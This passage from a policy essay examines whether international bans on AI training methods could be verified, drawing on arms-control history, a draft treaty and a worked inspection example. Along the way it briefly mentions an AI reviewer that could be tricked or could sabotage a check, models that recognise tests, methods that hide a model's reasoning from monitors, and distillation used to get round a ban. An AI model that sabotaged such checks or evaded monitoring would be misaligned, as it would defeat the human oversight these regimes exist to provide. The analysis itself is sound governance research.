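Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Iraqi office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them reach Saddam.

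Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and no inspectors were needed. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. Only close inspection could have shown what a factory was making, and Britain opposed it for fear of revealing how few weapons it had.

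AI methods are more like the aircraft, because a firm can use a banned method on the same chips, in the same building and with mostly the same code as a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections when the restricted thing is small, quick to produce at many sites and similar to something legal, and a training method meets all these conditions. They also expect trouble when inspecting the restricted thing could expose other secrets. An inspector who reads a firm's training code to look for one method will see the others, which may be legal and more valuable.

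A ban on a secret training method could teach the method to every government that helps enforce the ban. Inspectors would need a good description of the method before they started, and anyone who understands it well enough to recognise it can explain it to engineers at home. This is another way in which a method is harder to ban than a missile, which an inspector cannot take home.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around a similar problem in the 1980s, while negotiating the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. Both sides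 knew that this could miss some violations, but they accepted it. An equivalent for AI would have to recognise a banned method without revealing the rest of the firm's code.

A neutral inspector who reported only "yes" or "no" would also help, if both governments trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Iraq's experience with the CIA gives them some reason to worry about infiltration. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty over political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, also sometimes makes arms control possible, because rivals hedge with a lightly monitored agreement or take a calculated risk on an intensively monitored one.

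### Is it safer to know how far ahead a rival is?

Even without an agreement, governments might tell each other more about their progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this could intensify a race rather than calm it. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus care, wins. The winner's chance of success equals its level of care, and if it fails, it causes a disaster. How much the teams mind a rival winning, called enmity, varies from case to case.

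The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. In the first case, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and differences in ability matter twice as much as differences in care. In the second, enmity is half as strong and ability matters half as much as care.

| What the teams know | High enmity, ability matters more | Lower enmity, care matters more |
|---|---|---|
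| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Both cases are safest when teams know nothing about their chances, because a team then gains little by taking risks. Which of the other two rows is safer depends on the case. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind, however capable they both are.

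Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead turns into victory. When decisiveness is low, states have little to gain from skipping precautions. Public information is then safer than private information, because a state that finds it is far behind may try less hard. Private information is safer when decisiveness is high, because learning that the race is close can push both states to drop their precautions.

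Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 gave the Americans accurate information about a close rival, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen as illustrations, and wounded pride could explain the American response to Sputnik just as easily.

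So far, a lead of a few months in AI methods has not been decisive, since American and Chinese developers have continued to release competitive models. This favours openness about progress. A method that let AI systems do most of a firm's research might change that, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

Both models treat ability as fixed, so learning about a competitor's strength doesn't make a team any stronger. With AI methods, information about a rival's lead is hard to separate from information that helps a state catch up. If Washington told Beijing that an American firm was a year ahead, Chinese developers might compete less fiercely. If it also explained how the firm had got there, the gap could shrink to a few months, which is dangerous when small leads are decisive. A sensible exchange would cover test results and safety problems before it covered training.

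A government could also share some knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If such sharing raised the value of mutual restraint in the earlier example from 3 to 3.5 a month, the agreement could survive a detection delay of nine months instead of six. The dispute over distillation makes such an offer from Washington unlikely.

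### The gas centrifuge

In 1960, governments tried to stop a secret method, the gas centrifuge, from spreading, and historians can now follow the attempt in declassified documents. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, from the heavier ones. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect thousands in a "cascade". The American wartime bomb project had abandoned centrifuges, which kept breaking down, for a much more expensive process.

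The Soviet Union solved the technical problems of the gas centrifuge with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. It lost control of the method when it let one of them, Gernot Zippe, return to the West. Zippe briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1957, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). He then rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia. A company team of no more than 15 people started from that design and had a working cascade within 15 months.

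By February 1960, American officials were worried that centrifuges would spread. Their contractor, Union Carbide, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could use them to produce bomb-grade uranium in about five years, and a country such as Israel or Brazil in six and a half. A small plant would use little electricity and be easy to hide. The United States could classify its own research, but the West Germans and the Dutch were doing theirs openly. The commission's classification chief warned in a December 1959 memo, published by the National Security Archive, that both countries matched or surpassed the Americans in the field.

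American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 to ask for secrecy. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, describes the difficulties they met:

- West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and feared that secret uranium research would look like a weapons programme.
- Its law did not allow it to classify the work if British or Dutch research remained open.
- German scientists had already published widely on how gas flows inside a centrifuge and on how to connect the machines.

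Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch programme, thought secrecy could still work because the Germans had not released their practical know-how. The Americans adopted this more modest aim. A State Department adviser told Congress that August, "What we are trying to classify are any further developments". John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could really control the secret but thought it was worth trying.

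The talks then leaked. A trade publication reported them in August, which infuriated the Germans, and in October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make a bomb. Talks meant to keep the centrifuge quiet had ended up publicizing why it mattered. West Germany classified its work anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments never wrote the arrangement down, and officials later called it a "gentlemen's agreement".

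### What did the secrecy achieve?

Secrecy probably delayed other countries. In revised estimates from 1964, Union Carbide calculated that an industrial country would need eight years to build a plant on its own, but five if it knew something of the American work. For a country with less industry, the figures were about nine years and seven. These estimates imply that secrecy added two or three years, but they were a contractor's forecasts and couldn't be tested.

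Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, gives a reason to think the delay was real. American and British engineers improved the centrifuge together in the 1960s through years of face-to-face exchanges. If specialists with good access to one another's work learned this way, outsiders with only the published papers would have missed a lot. Krige also found that the exchanges mixed the two countries' contributions so thoroughly that people disputed whose knowledge it was. AI firms could easily have a similar dispute, because researchers move between them and bring half-finished ideas along.

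Secrecy did not stop the centrifuge from spreading. In the mid-1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from Urenco's Dutch plant. Urenco was a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. Pakistan built its own enrichment plant, and Khan's network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

Better security at Urenco might have prevented the theft but not the wider spread. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of about 20 national programmes. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly any state can now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries managed it with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s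 and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. The 1960 agreement may therefore have helped for a decade or two, although the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the difficulty of building the machines.

Most of the countries that learned to build centrifuges never built a bomb. This is hard to explain with a theory based on detection, because a 1961 American study had rated the chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant as very poor. Kemp argues that most states faced no serious threat, valued their economic and political ties with countries that opposed proliferation, and accepted that responsible states did without nuclear weapons. In the earlier condition, T was not much higher than R for them, and may have been lower. A state with so little to gain from cheating will keep an agreement even if it is unlikely to be caught.

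### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 1960 talks were between allies who wanted to keep a technology from everyone else. None of the four gave up the centrifuge, and three later used it to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. So the case is a fair test of whether governments can slow the spread of a method by agreeing to keep it secret. It is much weaker evidence on whether rivals such as the United States and China could agree not to use a method.

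The timescales also differ greatly. It took a little over a year to get from the first American warnings to the Dutch decision, which was acceptable when a new country needed at least five years to build a plant. A rival AI firm might need only a few months. Even with stolen designs, Pakistan had to buy specialised equipment through a secret network and then make thousands of delicate machines work together. A leading AI firm already owns chips that can run a new method, so there are fewer purchases for a government to notice or block. (For a firm short of chips, export controls do some of the same work as controls on centrifuge parts.)

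By the end of 1966, only about 500 or 600 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets. Scher puts the number of potential contributors to frontier AI in the tens of thousands, and most of them can change jobs when they like. Centrifuge operators also didn't have to worry about anything like distillation, because they didn't let the public use their machines.

Kemp recommends focusing less on controlling technology and more on why states want weapons. That advice applies best to a method like recurrent depth, whose basic idea is already public. Limiting its use depends on developers that could use many loops choosing not to. Sweden and Italy made a comparable choice when they learned to enrich uranium and stopped short of a bomb, but they had little use for one. An AI firm that turned down a more efficient way to reason would be giving up an advantage in its main business, and would want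 to know that its competitors had turned it down too.

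## Could a ban on a method be verified?

No government is known to have checked whether a foreign AI firm was avoiding a particular training method, so the evidence consists of proposals, rough feasibility estimates and some early engineering work. The most detailed proposed ban is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

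### What would the ban say?

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine checks on the agreement. Of the four kinds it lists, two concern methods: better ways of training general-purpose models that would significantly raise their capabilities or dramatically cut the computation they need, and ways of training a model outside monitored facilities. The other two concern the design and manufacture of AI chips. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

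A new international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. The United States and China would form the council above it, and each could veto the council's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the boundary between the two categories at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would let officials respond to a new method in days, faster than ordinary treaty amendments allow.

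It is hard to tell whether Article VIII would cover recurrent depth, because that would depend on whether officials thought its gains "significant" or "dramatic". The article is about capability, so it might allow a method that hid a model's reasoning without making the model much more capable, unless officials decided that the method interfered with checks on the agreement.

The draft has a simpler rule for large training runs. Any run of more than 10^22 calculations could use only techniques on an approved list, so recurrent depth would be forbidden in those runs until the international body added it. Runs above 10^24 calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 took, would be illegal whatever the method. With an approved list, inspectors don't have to judge how important a new method is, but developers have to wait for approval to use even harmless ones.

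### What are the objections?

The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that banning whole categories of research is difficult when many private companies already have the know-how. To resolve unclear cases, they propose an office that would issue rulings every day, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. This would help a company that asks first, but researchers often cannot predict what an idea will lead to, and the office would have wide discretion. American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed ideas as secret from the start. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

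On the harm to science, the drafters agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because a limit on computation would not last by itself. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^24 calculations now would need far fewer in four years:

10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable. A single invention could speed up this shift, and the drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

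This argument depends on the threefold figure. If the most important methods bring most of their gains in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, small computers will take longer to become dangerous, and there is less reason to ban small-scale research.

The agreement would also mean going without more capable general models, possibly for decades, though existing models could stay in service and specialised tools could keep improving. The drafters accept this because they think even a 10% risk of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to accept it, however good the inspections are.

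A government could also misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. The drafters reply that if superintelligence is built on the present course, between one and ten people could end up controlling the world's most powerful technology. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The drafters also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control, which would be useful whenever superintelligence is expected, but they leave most of the details to later negotiators.

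### The 28 mechanisms

Scher, one of the four drafters, later catalogued 28 mechanisms that governments could use to verify such a research ban. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are being used, and three for stopping dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Some are familiar, such as interviews and search warrants, while others, such as lie detectors, have a poor scientific record. Scher accepts that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

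**Whistleblower channels.** A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Scher recommends anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The precedent is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find covert projects. He names no specific weakness in the channels, but a project with few employees has few potential informants, and an international body might have no fines from which to pay rewards.

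**Resident auditors.** Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Scher suggests doing the same at selected AI firms, where auditors could notice restricted research that an occasional visitor would miss. Firms would probably prefer to keep records and hand them over on request. Scher thinks this would be easier to introduce but would provide weaker evidence. The nuclear precedent is less demanding because those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Under the draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so a Chinese official might work inside OpenAI and see secrets unrelated to the ban.

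An AI system could read a firm's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only about breaches, such as a new training algorithm in a program. It would serve much the same purpose as the missile sensor of the 1980s. Programmers already use automated tools, including AI models, to look for bugs and security flaws. But it would be difficult to assure a foreign government that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing model is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check.

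*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the missile sensor measured neutrons, and experts could independently check its readings against objective standards. AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will cause harm. The lack of such a test matters less for a ban on a named architecture, because a reviewer can look for specific instructions in the code without having to predict what the model will do.

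**Review of large training runs.** Developers would submit the code for every training run on monitored chips, or at least for those above a certain size. Inspectors or their software would check that every method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. This would prevent a group that had secretly developed a banned method from using it on the world's largest clusters. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms but cites no precedent for it. The review would not catch a method that someone both developed and used in data centres unknown to the inspectors.

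**Tests for unexplained gains.** If an agreement has stopped both larger training runs and research on better methods, a sudden improvement in models would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. Scher cites no treaty precedent for such tests, though government institutes already test advanced models for other reasons. Inspectors need access to the model, so they cannot test one whose existence is secret. A high score would not be proof of a violation, because researchers are bad at predicting how capable a training run will make a model, and some models can recognise a test. These tests suit a complete halt better than a ban on one method, since models could keep improving by legal means under a narrow ban.

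### A worked inspection

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use recurrent depth in a training run of more than 10^22 calculations, and adopt the draft's inspection rules. An American developer wants to train an ordinary 60-layer model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text. At six calculations per weight per token, that takes:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22

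This is above the limit, so the developer has to report the run in advance and provide the training code, the training data and the estimate. American and Chinese inspectors study the material under supervision, and neither may take data away. Training can't begin until both have approved it in writing.

The inspectors look first at the code that defines the model's architecture. If the model is looped, they will find an instruction that sends the output of a later layer back to an earlier one. They can see how often the loop repeats without knowing how well the model performs.

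Inspectors who have read a developer's training code must also confirm that the chips are running it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called partial re-running. The developer saves copies of the model's weights during training. A verifier starts from one copy, repeats a short stretch of the training, and compares the result with the next copy. The two should match if the developer declared the code it actually used. Scher and Thiergart think this could confirm almost any property of a training run, including the architecture, but it needs a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the model.

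The amount of computation offers a cruder check. If the model actually had the loops of the earlier 60-layer example, it would run 100 layers per token. The total would rise accordingly:

6 × 10^22 × (100 ÷ 60) = 10^23

Inspectors who knew how heavily the chips had been used, and for how long, could notice that the run had used two-thirds more computation than declared. But developers often repeat calculations for an innocent reason, to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, this raises the total computation by half. An unexpected excess would therefore justify more questions but would not prove a breach.

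The inspectors would still know little about how the developer arrived at its design, because that work may have involved only small experiments. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and performs about 8 × 10^15 calculations a second at half its top speed.

| Job | Calculations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All the experiments behind a typical published method | 10^21 | 1.5 days |
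| Smallest run that inspectors must approve | 10^22 | 15 days |
| Largest run the draft allows | 10^24 | 4 years |
| A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13 years |

A researcher could test a loop on a small model in an afternoon or a week, and inspectors would have no realistic chance of noticing. Lowering the limit would not help much, because a regime that covered every such experiment would have to include many universities and small businesses. But a developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, because on 16 chips the model would be obsolete many years before it was finished.

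Groups of thousands of chips are easier to find, but some could still be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That is over 600 times the size of the largest group that the draft would leave unmonitored. To find groups between those sizes, governments would have to rely on sales records, building permits, informants and spies. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

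Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known sites. Yet this is the part most likely to keep working as methods improve, because inspectors can watch each chip individually. Finding hidden sites gets harder as a breach requires less computation, and they expect it to fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the political question of whether a state would let inspectors in.

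The draft is weak on verification. Any party could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such inspections, although Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

For recurrent depth, it may be acceptable that inspectors would miss small experiments. Researchers have already published the basic idea, so the agreement would only have to keep it out of leading models, which need large training runs. Inspectors would also see the code before training began, well within the few months they had to discover cheating in the previous section's example, which used invented numbers.

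The ban's wording would be a bigger problem, since a developer could legally add ordinary layers instead. If the two governments cared about monitorability, they would do better to limit "opaque serial depth", the measure Redwood Research recommended. An inspector could calculate it from the same code.

An unknown method is harder to ban. Inspectors would need the approved list and would have to query everything that was not on it.

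### Copied answers and automated research

If a firm outside the agreement trained a looped model and sold access to it, a firm inside the agreement could train an ordinary model on the looped model's answers. Inspectors would find ordinary layers and training code. The firm would have complied with the ban on recurrent depth, but its model would have gained some of the abilities that recurrent depth made possible. A test for unexplained gains might detect the improvement, but it could not show whether the improvement came from copied answers, better data or a secret method.

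Inspectors could look at the training data as well as the code. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit how much AI-written text developers use, or which models may produce it. Inspectors would then need to prove that a model was trained only on the declared data, and the techniques for this are not ready. Negotiators would also struggle to define which improvements in data to forbid, because developers use AI-written text for many ordinary purposes.

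Automated research would weaken the checks that depend on people. Whistleblowers, interviews and employment records are useful because advanced AI research currently needs rare experts, whom a government can try to track. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its previous level. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project will mainly need chips and a capable model, so there will be fewer people whom the law could deter or who might report the project. In Epoch AI's 2026 experiments, models failed to match a recent human invention, which suggests that AI systems could not yet do most of the work.

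Automation would also help inspectors in one way, because recording everything a firm's AI agents did would be far less controversial than constantly surveilling employees, who have good legal and moral objections. Many AI companies already scan users' requests and their models' replies for forbidden activities, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign government that the scanning covered every relevant chip would be much harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

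### How ready are the tools?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce various mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors reading code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| AI systems that examine secrets and report only a result | Medium | 1–4 years |
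| Partial re-running of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They had low confidence in most of the figures, which rest on assumptions they called very optimistic, including political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. No government has shown that kind of determination about AI verification, so most of these mechanisms may have progressed less in the two years since than Scher and Thiergart estimated.

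Scher's 2026 catalogue similarly finds that governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly easily, while most ways of checking what chips are doing still need substantial research. The easy mechanisms mainly help to find secret projects. Governments would need several of the harder ones for the inspection in the worked example.

Governments could make up for some of the missing verification technology by granting inspectors more access. If nobody trusts an automated reviewer, human inspectors can read the code, though this puts the firm's other secrets at greater risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of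 sample chips and a constant watch for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Engineers have started to work on the gaps. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that a small group was developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the verification hardware developer Amodo, presents such tools as an answer to that summer's open letter from AI company employees. Amodo would benefit commercially if governments agreed.

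*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both governments consider secure. The record would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would need further tools to tell from it whether a run had complied with an agreement.

No governments seem to have publicly tried any of this together. On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the possible mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research, testing, and discussion with officials and companies.

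*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using the enforcement of chip export controls to test tools that a later AI agreement could adopt. One tool estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. This could reveal that somebody had moved the chip to another country, but not which training method it was running.
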